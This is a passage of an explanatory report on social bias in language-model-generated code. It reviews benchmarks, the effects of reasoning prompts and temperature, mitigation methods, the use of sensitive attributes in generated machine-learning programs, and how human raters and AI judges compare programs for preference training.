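Du and colleagues also asked the models to write test cases. For example, a model might have to make up a patient with a high risk of HIV, and the patient's sex and race could reveal a stereotype. Nine of the 11 models got worse fairness scores for test cases than for functions.

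In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) removed the example function. Their benchmark, SocialBias-Bench, has 343 tasks, such as deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit, a licence or a university award. The model receives a description of a person's record, which mixes relevant and sensitive attributes, and writes a function that returns true or false. Solar, a testing tool from the researchers' earlier work, then runs the function on records that differ in only one of seven attributes: race, age, gender, religion, education, employment status or marital status.

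One biased function for choosing suitable journalists required a journalism degree and excluded transgender people. The table shows the code bias scores for four models, each of which wrote five programs per task.

| Model | Any attribute | Age | Gender | Race | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.58% | 31.25% | 20.93% | 19.42% | 33.24% |
| Codechat-bison (Google) | 40.06% | 21.81% | 14.69% | 10.44% | 10.44% |
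| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33% | 14.69% | 5.25% | 4.31% | 22.74% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.34% | 10.50% | 10.90% | 7.81% | 17.49% |

These models were already old when the study appeared in May 2026, so the scores say little about the current leading models.

### The bias rate and preference entropy

The code bias score treats a one-point advantage and a total exclusion alike. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, therefore used two measures. The bias rate is the share of programs that give different scores to different groups. It resembles the code bias score, but an automatic tool looks for rules in the code that add or subtract points according to a sensitive attribute, without running the program. Preference entropy describes how evenly a program distributes the points:

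PE = −(1 / log K) Σ_i p_i log p_i

Here K is the number of groups and p_i is group i's share of the points. Equal shares give an entropy of 1.

The biased function at the start of this section adds 5 points for men and 3 for women, so the shares are 62.5% and 37.5% and the entropy is 0.95. The function counts fully towards the bias rate even though its entropy is close to the maximum. If it added only 1 point for women, the entropy would be 0.65.

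High entropy does not always mean that a bias is mild. A function that adds 2 points for men and none for women gives men the same two-point advantage as the original function, but its entropy is almost 0 because men receive all the points. The gap between the scores is what matters to an applicant, so the average entropy of about 0.8 in this study doesn't show that the biased programs did little harm.

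### Conflicting results on reasoning

Writing a reasoning trace could make a model less likely to treat sex as relevant to a job, or it could bring out stereotypes that the model would not otherwise have used. Sun and colleagues tested nine open models on FairCoder's tasks, with and without reasoning. They got ordinary models to reason by telling them "Let's think step-by-step!" and switched built-in reasoning on or off in the others. The prompts did not mention fairness.

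Reasoning lowered the average bias rate from 0.64 to 0.40. It also lowered average code quality from 0.72 to 0.59, according to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. Four models account for most of both changes:

| Model | Bias rate without reasoning | Bias rate with reasoning | Quality without reasoning | Quality with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
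| CodeLlama 7B | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Average of the other five | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning about fairness distracted some models from writing good code. Alternatively, the measure may have counted broken code as fair. The automatic tool checks for a scoring rule that uses the sensitive attribute, so a program too incomplete to contain such a rule would pass. Running the programs rated fair would help distinguish between the two explanations. Among the five models whose code did not get worse on average, reasoning made little difference to bias.

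Rabbi and colleagues reported the opposite effect when they added "Let's think step by step. Consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness" to the prompts. The code bias score rose from 60.58% to 72.65% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 40.06% to 55.51% for Codechat-bison. CodeLlama's score fell slightly, to 25.72%, but the change was not statistically significant.

The result for the fourth model, Claude 3 Haiku, is doubtful. Its overall score and all seven attribute scores are identical to those the paper reports for a run with the ordinary prompt in a separate test of temperature, which suggests a copying error. The step-by-step prompt therefore clearly increased bias in only two models.

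The researchers also combined the same step-by-step instruction with a persona, telling each model that it was "a fair and impartial code developer". This raised the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Codechat-bison and Claude 3 Haiku, and lowered CodeLlama's to 25.13%. Rabbi and colleagues argue that such instructions bring out stereotypes the models have already learned, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

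Both sets of results can be correct. Solar counts only programs that run, so broken code cannot lower its score. If broken code explains much of the fall that Sun and colleagues found, the two studies conflict much less than they seem to. The studies also used different models, and the tasks with the fair example function gave the models something to copy.

Prompt wording may also matter. A vague instruction to ensure fairness could lead a model to write rules that help disadvantaged groups, which would count as biased in both studies. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which the reasoning trace included a warning against disadvantaging certain groups, and the resulting code added a point for applicants who were male or belonged to a minority.

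A more specific kind of reasoning worked better for GPT-4o. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, prompted the model to consider which attributes a task needed and which to avoid. In functions that estimated income, the share biased by sex fell from 78% to 5%, but the share biased by age fell only from 99% to 89%. The instruction named no sensitive attributes, and GPT-4o seems to have recognised sex as sensitive much more readily than age.

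Longer reasoning had no consistent effect either. When Sun and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning limit from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the model's bias rate fell from 0.56 to 0.35, but its code quality also fell, from 0.63 to 0.46. The bias rate of Qwen3-8B, which has built-in reasoning, stayed between 0.62 and 0.66. What a model reasons about appears to matter more than whether or how long it reasons.

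### Whether the prompts invite the bias

All these benchmarks give the model the sensitive attribute. A model might use "sex" because its presence in a list of inputs suggests that the programmer wants it used, in which case the experiment would mainly measure how well the model follows instructions. This objection is strongest against the 2023 prompts, which require a choice between groups. It is weaker for FairCoder, where the example function shows how to score people without using sensitive attributes.

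Chen and colleagues tested the objection using German credit records with nine attributes, including sex, housing, job and savings. They asked GPT-4o for functions to assess credit risk, and counted a function as biased if changing a person's sex would alter the outcome for about 10% or more of the people in the data. When the prompt told GPT-4o to use every attribute, 62% of its functions were biased by sex. When the prompt let it select the essential attributes, the figure fell to 21%.

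The wording of the prompt therefore explains much of the bias, but probably not all of it. When GPT-4o could choose which attributes to use, sex affected more of the functions than housing (3%) or the person's job (15%), although both of these seem more relevant to credit risk. When the prompt also named sex as a protected attribute that could lead to discrimination, none of the functions were biased by sex.

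The same study found higher rates in a set of US census records, but there the task was to estimate whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Age and marital status can help predict income, so using them may be justified if the result is only a statistical estimate. Using them would be harder to justify if a bank relied on the same function to decide who could borrow. The credit result is better evidence of bias because that function is meant for judging whether to trust someone with a loan.

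Supplying sensitive attributes is also realistic, because staff records often contain a date of birth and sex, and a coding agent that opens the database will see both even if the programmer never mentions them. The scores are therefore useful for programs that handle such records, though they do not measure how much of all generated code is biased. Adding an irrelevant but harmless attribute, such as favourite colour, would provide an extra control. If models used it as often as they used sex, a habit of using every available input would explain the results better than a social stereotype would.

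### Corpus, size and tuning

These experiments mostly tested finished models, so the link between biased functions and the training corpus is largely an assumption. The most direct evidence comes from Codex, where biases in the generated comments seem to have come from GPT-3's general training text. This does not establish where biased functions come from, because repeating a stereotype in a comment is different from applying it in a function.

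Human feedback is also not necessary for a model to write biased code. Codex, one of the older models, was trained without it, yet completed most of the loaded prompts by naming a group. However, those prompts were so leading that the result is weak evidence of how much bias the training data would cause in ordinary use.

Rabbi and colleagues found that when generated code used race, the group it favoured varied by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured Black people, Codechat-bison white people, CodeLlama Asian people, and Claude 3 Haiku Hispanic and Asian people. Since all four models had the same tasks, the researchers attribute the differences to training data and tuning. That is reasonable, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of training data from those of tuning, because the models differed in both.

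In later results, bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Without reasoning, the bias rate was 0.60 for Qwen3-8B, 0.71 for the 14B model and 0.56 for the 32B model. On Du and colleagues' fairness score, which runs from 0 to 1, the two sizes of Llama 2 got 0.83 and 0.84 for functions. A competent model can write a fair function for these tasks, so greater skill does not necessarily raise the score the way it probably did with the loaded prompts.

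Some results suggest that tuning matters. If models only repeated old stereotypes about work, they would probably favour men for many occupations, but the models in the FairCoder study tended to favour women. Du and colleagues suggest that the models put gender diversity ahead of stereotypes. In the census task, race affected none of GPT-4o's functions, but marital status affected 93%. Developers may have tuned models more carefully against the best-known forms of discrimination, but the models could also have learned to treat race and marital status differently from public writing about discrimination. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the same model before and after tuning.

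Changing the temperature can change how biased a model's code is, even though the model's parameters stay the same. When Rabbi and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.2, CodeLlama's code bias score rose from 28.50% to 65.19%, while Codechat-bison's fell from 40.06% to 19.36%. A lower temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be chosen, and that token can be biased even when most of the probability belongs to fair alternatives. If a model at a temperature of 1 gave one biased continuation a probability of 30% and each of seven fair ones 10%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the biased one's probability to 56%. If the most probable continuation were fair, the same change would reduce bias.

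### Remedies

Naming the sensitive attribute was the simplest effective remedy. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it reduced the measured bias to zero for every attribute in all three data sets. But the programmer has to know which attributes to name. A less explicit approach, asking GPT-4o what information it needed before showing it the available attributes, gave mixed results. Among functions that predicted whether defendants would commit another crime, the share biased by race rose from 7% to 80%.

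Test results can help a model correct code it has already written. Huang and colleagues found that instructions alone lowered GPT-4's code bias score from 59.88% to 36.23%. When they gave it their bias test results and asked it to fix the code, the score fell to 10.48% with the same simple prompting strategy and to 4.79% with the best one. The test results identified the exact attribute that changed the outcome, so GPT-4 did not have to infer it. However, the researchers used the same kind of test to guide the repairs and to measure their success, so any bias the tests missed would remain.

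Rabbi and colleagues built a system that does not need test results. Before GPT-3.5 Turbo writes any code, one agent sorts the attributes into required and forbidden ones, treating an attribute as forbidden if the task gives no reason to use it. After the code is written, other agents review and repair it in up to three rounds. The code bias score fell from 48.40% before the repairs to 16.91% after. The programs' accuracy in using the required attributes and leaving out the rest rose from 75.80% to 83.97%.

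The figure for employment status was an exception, falling only from 22.16% to 16.62%. The researchers suggest that the reviewing agent accepted rules about employment because employment and income are related in real life. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so it could make the same mistaken assumption twice.

General fairness instructions again did not help when the researchers divided the work among agents acting as a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. The score was 24.49% without such an instruction and 31.06% when every agent received one. Each version wrote only one program per task, and the difference could be due to chance. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that giving every agent a general instruction will help.

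Sun and colleagues tried to correct a model's reasoning before it wrote any code. Their system, ProbeDebias, adds a fixed sentence to the end of a reasoning trace: "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes." A small trained add-on makes the model assign this sentence a higher probability after a biased trace than after a fair one. If the system detects bias, a second model rewrites and shortens the trace, and the original model writes its code from the new version.

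Across five models, this lowered the average bias rate from 0.56 to 0.09 and barely changed code quality (0.77 to 0.76). Shortening the traces accounted for much of the improvement. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, shortening alone lowered the rate from 0.58 to 0.30, removing biased reasoning alone lowered it to 0.27, and doing both lowered it to 0.09.

The improvement did not transfer well to other tasks. When the researchers applied the system to 32 of Solar's tasks without retraining it, the share of biased programs from Qwen2.5-Coder fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. That difference could be due to chance, since the test included only 320 programs. The new tasks covered situations such as housing and public benefits, and attributes such as religion, that were absent from the tasks used to develop the system. A repair that works on one benchmark may rely on features typical of that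 benchmark's biased programs.

### Detecting bias in finished code

Programmers could also ask a model to check code for bias before they use it. Basha and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 784 short Python programs that two people had labelled by hand. Their labels covered six types of bias:

- naming or documentation bias, such as a function name that links a group with an insult
- stereotypes, which associate a trait with a group
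- demographic bias, which gives a group an advantage or disadvantage
- representational bias, which leaves some groups out of a favourable category
- threshold bias, such as a rigid age limit
- proxy bias, which uses another attribute as a stand-in for a sensitive one

Gemini 2.5 Pro found about 98% of the biases the human annotators identified, and about 86% of its labels were correct. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 found 67%, and only 48% of its labels were correct. But all 784 programs contained at least one bias, so the test did not measure how often the models would find bias in unbiased code. The researchers had also refined their instructions on 600 of the same programs, which probably helped Gemini.

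All 784 programs had naming or documentation bias, but the models may not have chosen the names. Basha and colleagues credit the programs to Huang and colleagues, although the counts and function names match the 2023 data set of Liu and colleagues, whose prompts supplied names such as "find_superficial_people". If the programs came from that data set, the 100% figure mainly reflects the prompts that people wrote.

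Proxy bias was by far the hardest type to detect. Gemini found only one of the five examples and wrongly reported this bias in more than 30 other programs. Five examples are too few for a reliable estimate, but the usual tests also miss proxies. A function that deducts points for a career break could disadvantage many women, yet a test that changes only the applicant's sex would not detect this, because a man and a woman with identical work histories would get the same score. The published scores therefore probably miss some of the unequal treatment that generated code would cause in practice.

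## Race and sex as inputs to generated machine-learning programs

Most of the functions in those benchmarks apply rules that a person can read. Much of the software that scores people in practice instead derives its rules from past records. In April 2026, Bui and colleagues published a test of the code that models write when asked for such software. They found that this code used sensitive attributes far more often than code with readable rules did. As a control, they also included harmless attributes with no bearing on the task, which most earlier studies had not done.

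### A readable rule and a trained predictor

Suppose a bank wants a program that decides who gets a loan. A code model could write either of these:

```python
# Explicit rule: anyone can read what sex does
def approve(a):
    return a.savings > 5000 and a.sex == "male"

# Trained predictor: sex is one input in a list
inputs = ["savings", "job", "housing", "sex"]
model = LogisticRegression()
model.fit(past_loans[inputs], past_loans["repaid"])
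```

The predictor is trained on a table of past loans, with a row for each borrower, a column for each attribute, and a column for whether the borrower repaid. The program converts any words to numbers and passes the chosen columns to a training algorithm, which gives each input a weight and adjusts the weights until the predictions match the recorded results as closely as possible. The bank then applies those weights to new applicants.

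The second fragment does not show how sex affects an application. The effect depends on a weight that exists only after training, and it could favour men, favour women or be close to zero. Bui and colleagues therefore describe the bias in explicit rules as overt and the bias in trained predictors as more covert. A reviewer who would immediately reject the first fragment might not notice sex in the second fragment's list of inputs.

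The code model usually writes the program without seeing the weights it will learn in training, so the model's main decision about fairness is which columns to include. For example, if a company's managers used to promote men more readily than equally good women, a predictor trained on their decisions with sex as an input can learn to give women lower scores.

### The experiment

Bui and colleagues used seven public data sets, several of them standard in fairness research. They cover incomes in a US census, German borrowers, criminal defendants in Florida, US law students, crime in American communities, a company's employees and people with health insurance. The researchers tested nine open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and several versions of Qwen, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

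Each prompt listed the available attributes and asked for a function. A single rule in the prompt determined whether the model had to use if-statements or build a trained predictor. Both conditions included the instruction to "only use useful attributes". The researchers had deliberately added some irrelevant attributes, such as a person's favourite colour or favourite prime number.

The researchers had Gemma 3 27B, one of the models under test, read each program without running it and identify the attributes that influenced its decisions. Gemma's answers were about 98% accurate on a sample of 126 programs that a researcher labelled by hand. The resulting score counts any sensitive attribute that a program uses, whereas the code bias score counts one only if it changes the program's output.

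According to the study's abstract, sensitive attributes appeared in an average of 87.7% of cases when the models built trained predictors and 59.2% when they wrote if-statements. For some attributes the gap was much larger. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B showed no statistically significant use of race when it wrote if-statements to predict income, but used race in 94% of its predictors for the same task.

The models did not simply use every column. In its predictors, Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones. This does not show that the model applied a stereotype, because a model that kept whatever might improve accuracy would also keep age and drop an irrelevant attribute such as favourite prime number. A stricter test would compare race with a harmless attribute that is weakly predictive.

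The form of the program may explain part of the gap between the two conditions. An if-statement that uses race has to specify which group gains and by how much, while a predictor only needs race added to its list of inputs. In a test with the crime data, the researchers raised the number of non-sensitive attributes from 5 to 90. Llama's use of sensitive attributes fell from 90% to 20% in if-statements, but only from 95% to 93% in predictors. This fits the explanation, because predictors ordinarily take that many inputs, but it would be absurd to write a function with 90 rules by hand.

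If so, the low rates in if-statements are weak evidence of what a model would do in a program that can take any number of inputs. Models that routinely included race as an input to predictors could then have passed earlier benchmarks that relied on readable rules.

### Instructions to leave sensitive attributes out

Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment with four different extra instructions. One was a general request to avoid biased code, and another explicitly banned sensitive attributes without listing them. The other two added a request to think step by step to each of these. The first row of the table repeats the averages from the abstract, and the other rows are averages of the published figures for the nine open models.

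| Extra instruction | Sensitive attributes in if-statements | Sensitive attributes in predictors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 87.7% |
| Avoid biased code | 57.7% | 90.3% |
| Avoid biased code, thinking step by step | 48.1% | 81.6% |
| Use no sensitive attributes | 47.3% | 66.5% |
| Use no sensitive attributes, thinking step by step | 41.5% | 58.1% |

The general request had almost no effect, like the general warnings about security. Sensitive attributes still appeared in more than half of cases even when the explicit ban was combined with step-by-step reasoning. One of Llama's answers under that instruction left out favourite colour and favourite prime number, with the explanation that they might not be relevant, but trained a crime predictor on inputs that included "race" and "foreigners".

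Naming the prohibited attributes worked much better. When the prompt prohibited race, sex, age, foreign origin, city and region, the rate in Llama's predictors fell from 89.1% to 4.2%, and in Qwen2.5 72B's from 78.7% to 2.9%. The rate for the much smaller CodeGemma 7B fell only from 98.8% to 76.2%. Naming sex had also worked for GPT-4o in the credit task that Chen, Tang and Storer used.

The models could recognise the sensitive attributes they had failed to leave out. Bui and colleagues gave them 560 finished programs, half of which used sensitive attributes, and asked which programs used them. On average, the models' accuracy differed by less than 1.2 percentage points between predictors and if-statements, so sensitive inputs were no harder to spot in a predictor. The researchers suggest that an automatic check could warn programmers before they deploy such code. Programmers could then name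 the attributes to avoid.

### Whether using the attribute is a bias

The study treats every use of a sensitive attribute as a risk. It bases this on fairness through unawareness, the principle that an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) defined this principle in *Counterfactual Fairness* to criticise it, and much of the fairness research since then supports their criticism.

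The oldest objection to removing an attribute is that its proxies remain. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls these redundant encodings and gives the example of a social network that deletes users' stated sex and interest in men or women. Their activity would still almost certainly reveal who was gay. In lending, postcode, employment history and spending can act as proxies for race, as Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*. Bui and colleagues included city and region among the attributes to avoid, which covers some of these proxies, but they acknowledge that their method could miss others.

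Leaving an attribute out can also create new unfairness. In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else.

Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each drives aggressively. People's liking for red cars is measured in points, with one point for driving aggressively and one for belonging to the group that prefers red cars. An insurer that knows only the points cannot distinguish a careful member of that group from an aggressive driver outside it, because both have one point, so it would give each a 50% chance of being aggressive. Members of the group would always look 50 percentage points riskier than outsiders who drive the same way. An insurer that also knew each customer's race could subtract the extra point and charge everyone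 for their driving alone.

Real data show a similar effect for sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, using records from the same Florida county as the defendants' data set. The scores did not account for sex. Among defendants who scored seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who relied on the score would treat women as more dangerous than they were. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016.

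This argument is weaker for race. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. A predictor that used race to match arrest records more closely could reproduce that difference instead of correcting an error.

In tests on other data, removing the sensitive attribute sometimes made models fairer, but not reliably. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports the effect of removing it from models for four public policy problems. The models became somewhat fairer in two cases, did not change in a third, and became somewhat less fair on average in the fourth, which concerned the mental health of prisoners. For the law students' records, Kusner and colleagues found that a model without race and sex was still unfair by race, but was closer to fair than one that used both.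 That result depends on their assumptions about how race affects grades and test scores.

There are still good reasons to judge a program by its inputs. US law treats decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute as suspect, whatever their statistical merits. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) describes how developers take a legal risk if they use the attribute openly, but rarely get the best available balance of accuracy and fairness if they ignore it.

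Many people also object to using race and sex as inputs at all. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016) asked 100 online workers in the US which facts a program could fairly use to predict reoffending. Only 21% accepted race and 26% accepted gender, compared with 95% for the number of earlier offences. Acceptance rose to 42% for race and 55% for gender if using the attribute made the prediction more accurate. This suggests that people's objections to an input depend partly on whether it improves accuracy, so counting inputs is not enough to judge whether a program is fair.

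Bui and colleagues concede that whether a predictor trained with a sensitive attribute makes biased predictions depends on the data, but they argue that including the attribute creates the potential for discrimination. There can be a good reason to include it, because some methods of correcting unfairness, such as penalising a predictor for treating groups differently, require each person's group during training. To check whether the models had included it for this reason, the researchers read 180 predictors that used sensitive attributes, half of them written under the strictest general instruction. None contained such a correction, and all 180 used the attributes in ordinary training, which optimises for accuracy.

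This answers only part of the objection. It shows that the models were not deliberately correcting for unfairness, but ordinary training with sex as an input can be enough to stop a predictor from overstating women's risk, as the COMPAS scores did. Some of the predictors the study counts as biased could therefore be fairer than the same programs without that input.

Nobody has yet trained each generated predictor with and without its sensitive inputs and compared the errors for each group. The experiment would be fairly simple, since all seven data sets are public. Until it is done, the 87.7% is best read as a measure of how often models make a contested choice without being asked, not how often their programs discriminate.

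### Tutorial code as a possible source

Several of these data sets are standard teaching material. A typical exercise uses the census records to train a model that predicts income from all the other columns, including race and sex. The exercise is meant to teach the method and reach a high accuracy, and its predictions aren't used to decide anyone's loan. A code-generating model trained on thousands of such exercises could easily use race and sex as inputs in a program for a real bank.

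No published experiment has tested this explanation, and the evidence for it is indirect. Bui and colleagues leave the cause to future work. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the opening rows of well-known data sets, including the census records. Programmers often print those rows in the notebooks they publish. The models showed no sign of having memorised random rows from the census data, which suggests that they learned the opening rows from notebooks rather than from the full file. But Bui and colleagues studied neither model, and memorising a table is different from copying how people use it.

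If tutorials are the source, they also offer another explanation for the result with irrelevant attributes. Favourite colour is not a column in the original data, so no tutorial would include it. A model that copied the usual columns would keep race and drop favourite colour without judging whether either was relevant.

Extra training on code could strengthen this habit. When the prompt prohibited sensitive attributes without naming them, the four coding models still used them in 79% of cases on average, compared with 56% for the five general-purpose models. However, the two groups also differ in size, age and maker. The most closely matched models, Qwen3 Coder 30B and the general-purpose Qwen3 30B, used sensitive attributes in 79.1% and 70.9% of cases. When the prompt made only the general request to avoid bias, the coding model used them less often than the general-purpose one, in 93.1%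 of cases compared with 97.9%.

Other explanations have even less evidence. Among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest used sensitive attributes most, but the 14-billion model used them least, so size alone does not explain their use. Temperature also had little effect on Llama, whose rate of using them fell only from 89.1% to 83.8% as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. (The published table's two column headings seem to be swapped, since the higher figures are for predictors in the study's text and another table.) Nobody has compared one of these models before and after human preference feedback.

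Researchers could test the tutorial explanation by giving models invented data sets with unfamiliar column names and the same mix of attributes. If the models used race much less often there, they had probably been copying the familiar exercises. If they used it just as often, the cause would more likely be a general tendency to include any input that might improve accuracy. Researchers could also count how often public notebooks drop the sensitive columns. They could start with the 40 top-rated predictors that Biswas (2020) collected for *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* from Kaggle, a site where programmers share data and code.

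## What developers and AI judges prefer when they compare programs

For most of the biases described so far, nobody has compared the same model before and after training on human preference feedback, so the effect of that training is unknown. But researchers have studied the comparisons used in this training by showing people two programs and recording which one they choose. They have also tested AI judges, which are models that choose in place of a person. These studies measure preferences but do not show what any commercial model learned from them.

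### Correctness, speed and security

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked 18 developers to compare pairs of Python programs in which one was already known to be better. The worse program had failed unit tests in the correctness pairs and needed more processor instructions in the speed pairs. In the security pairs, an automatic checker had found a vulnerability in one program, and GPT-4o had written a version without it.

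Three developers judged each pair and the majority decided. A tie counted as half right. The published scores therefore also reveal how often the developers chose the better program, saw no difference or chose the worse one:

| Quality | Pairs | Score | Chose the better program | Tied | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Speed | 352 | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
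| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The developers' score of 59.7% is little better than guessing mainly because they called most pairs equally secure. They chose the secure program in about 47 pairs and the vulnerable one in about 7, and called the other 153 ties. Some of those ties may have been reasonable, because automatic checkers also flag harmless code. The developers made outright mistakes much more often when judging speed, picking the slower program in about a fifth of pairs.

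The developers seemed unaware of what they were missing. They never rated their confidence in a security judgement as low, and they rated it very high 19.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for speed and 31.8% for correctness. They spent an average of 6.8 minutes on each correctness pair and about 9 minutes on each speed or security pair. Their notes suggest that one reason for the difference is that they could test by hand whether a program worked, but needed specialist knowledge to judge its speed or security.

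### From votes to rewards

The Bradley–Terry rule, which reward models use to link scores to choices, can be rearranged to give the reward gap that a choice rate p implies:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rate of 84.9% implies a gap of 1.73 in favour of the correct program, and a rate of 59.7% implies a gap of 0.39 in favour of the secure one. The gap for correctness is therefore over four times as large. In the earlier password example, where the safe version starts with a 30% share, a gap of 0.39 would raise that share to 39%, and a gap of 1.73 would raise it to 71%.

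The size of the security gap depends on how a company treats ties. If it discarded them, 47 votes against 7 would imply a gap of 1.90. That is a strong signal, but it would come from only about a quarter of the pairs, and the reward model would learn nothing about security from the rest.

Some rating schemes don't allow ties. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia collected to train reward models, including 8,857 about code. Raters could call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, or reject both as invalid, but could not call them equal. A rater who sees no difference in security has to decide on other grounds, such as how well each answer explains its code, and may choose the vulnerable program because its explanation is better.

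The calculation also uses majority votes, which are usually more accurate than individual ones. If three raters made independent mistakes and never tied, the two majority rates would correspond to individual rates of about 75.5% and 56.5%. The gaps would shrink to 1.13 and 0.26, but their ratio would barely change.

Liu and colleagues also told the developers which quality to judge, whereas raters in ordinary feedback choose the better answer overall. When the researchers removed the criterion from the prompt for two AI judges they had trained, one judge's accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and the other's from 91.8% to 73.9%. They did not test the developers without the criterion, but people who aren't looking for vulnerabilities probably miss even more of them, so 0.39 may be too high for ordinary feedback.

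### Running the code before voting

Long programs are hard to judge by reading, and many raters would judge them better if they could run them. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a public website where two unnamed models answer the same request and the user can run both programs, click through the results and edit the code before voting. Over five months they collected more than 14,000 conversations. They kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which code had run.

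Two experienced programmers then ran the programs from 470 of these comparisons and voted without seeing the original result. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the two agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The experts therefore agreed with the public votes about as often as they agreed with each other. The study had no comparison group that voted without running the code, so it can't show how much running the code helped people.

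It did include that comparison for AI judges, which had to choose between the two answers or call a tie. Most became more accurate when they also received the results of running the code, such as screenshots and error messages. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy, for example, rose from 58.7% to 66.2% overall and from 56.4% to 76.5% for programs that draw diagrams. A few became less accurate, including InternVL3-78B, which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, perhaps because it handled the extra images badly.

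Running a program helps much less in judging its security. A weak password hash goes unnoticed, as it does in a unit test, and many other vulnerabilities appear only when somebody deliberately enters unusual input. Users of the site also interacted with the program for 30 seconds or less in 72% of the recorded sessions.

People comparing programs cared about what they could see. In one published example, a user checked that an event planner could save a test event, then complained that it was "very boring looking" and asked for emojis and brighter colours. That is reasonable for someone who wants an attractive website, but if many votes depend on appearance, a reward model trained on those votes will learn much more about colours than about password storage.

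### Preferences that people do not share

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) set out to study only preferences that reflect taste, as a preference for fewer comments usually does. This excludes errors of judgement, such as choosing a vulnerable program because its flaw went unnoticed, where the rater would presumably change the vote after learning about the flaw. The researchers assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in one of four ways: amount of commenting, division into small functions, computing time and memory use, or readability.

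Three of the study's 73 annotators rated each pair of programs on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Their ratings of the same pair differed by an average of 1.93 points for commenting, 1.81 for division into functions, 1.67 for computing cost and 1.49 for readability. Random ratings would differ by an average of 1.94 points, so one annotator's rating for commenting was almost no help in predicting another's. Each annotator could still have had a firm and consistent preference.

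A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot satisfy everyone when people disagree like this. If 60% of raters preferred heavily commented code, the model would learn to score such code 0.41 higher, and training would give everyone more comments, including the other 40%. This would be a systematic bias even though nobody had made a mistake. It would be fairly harmless, because users can see the comments and ask for fewer.

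Whether a preference reflects taste or error is less clear when programs differ in how much computation they need. One pair addressed the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items to pack within a weight limit. The first program tried every combination, which becomes impractically slow as the list grows, but it reported which items to pack. The second was much faster but gave only the total value. GPT-5 Mini strongly preferred the slow program, while the three annotators ranged from preferring it to slightly preferring the fast one.

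Neither program in this pair met every requirement in the task description. The description asked for both the value and the items, and the slow program did part of this that the fast one left out. The description also named the faster method, which the slow program did not use. A preference for either program could therefore be justified, although Mokhova and colleagues use the pair as an example of a model relying on something other than how much computation the programs need.

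Wang and colleagues filtered out disagreement between raters. Three to five people rated each pair, and the researchers kept the three ratings that were closest together. They discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Agreement in the published code data is high, at 0.897 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the filter produced part of that agreement. The filter removes both careless ratings and honest differences of taste. It could also remove the rating of the one person who noticed a vulnerability.

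The instructions shaped these ratings too. Raters wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and the guidelines for code told them to check for enough comments and an established coding style. A rater who praised an answer's comments may therefore have been following the guidelines rather than expressing a personal preference. Wang and colleagues mention no similar instruction about security.

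### What AI judges reward

On Liu and colleagues' pairs, AI judges had almost the opposite strengths from the developers. Mistral Large 2 scored 99.5% on security and Llama 3.1 405B scored 99.0%, far above the developers' 59.7%. But the best judge scored only 68.9% on correctness, compared with the developers' 84.9%. Developers could test a program, while the judges only read it. The security pairs may have been easy for a model, because GPT-4o had written all the secure versions and the judges could have recognized its style. These were 2024 models, so newer judges may do considerably better on correctness.

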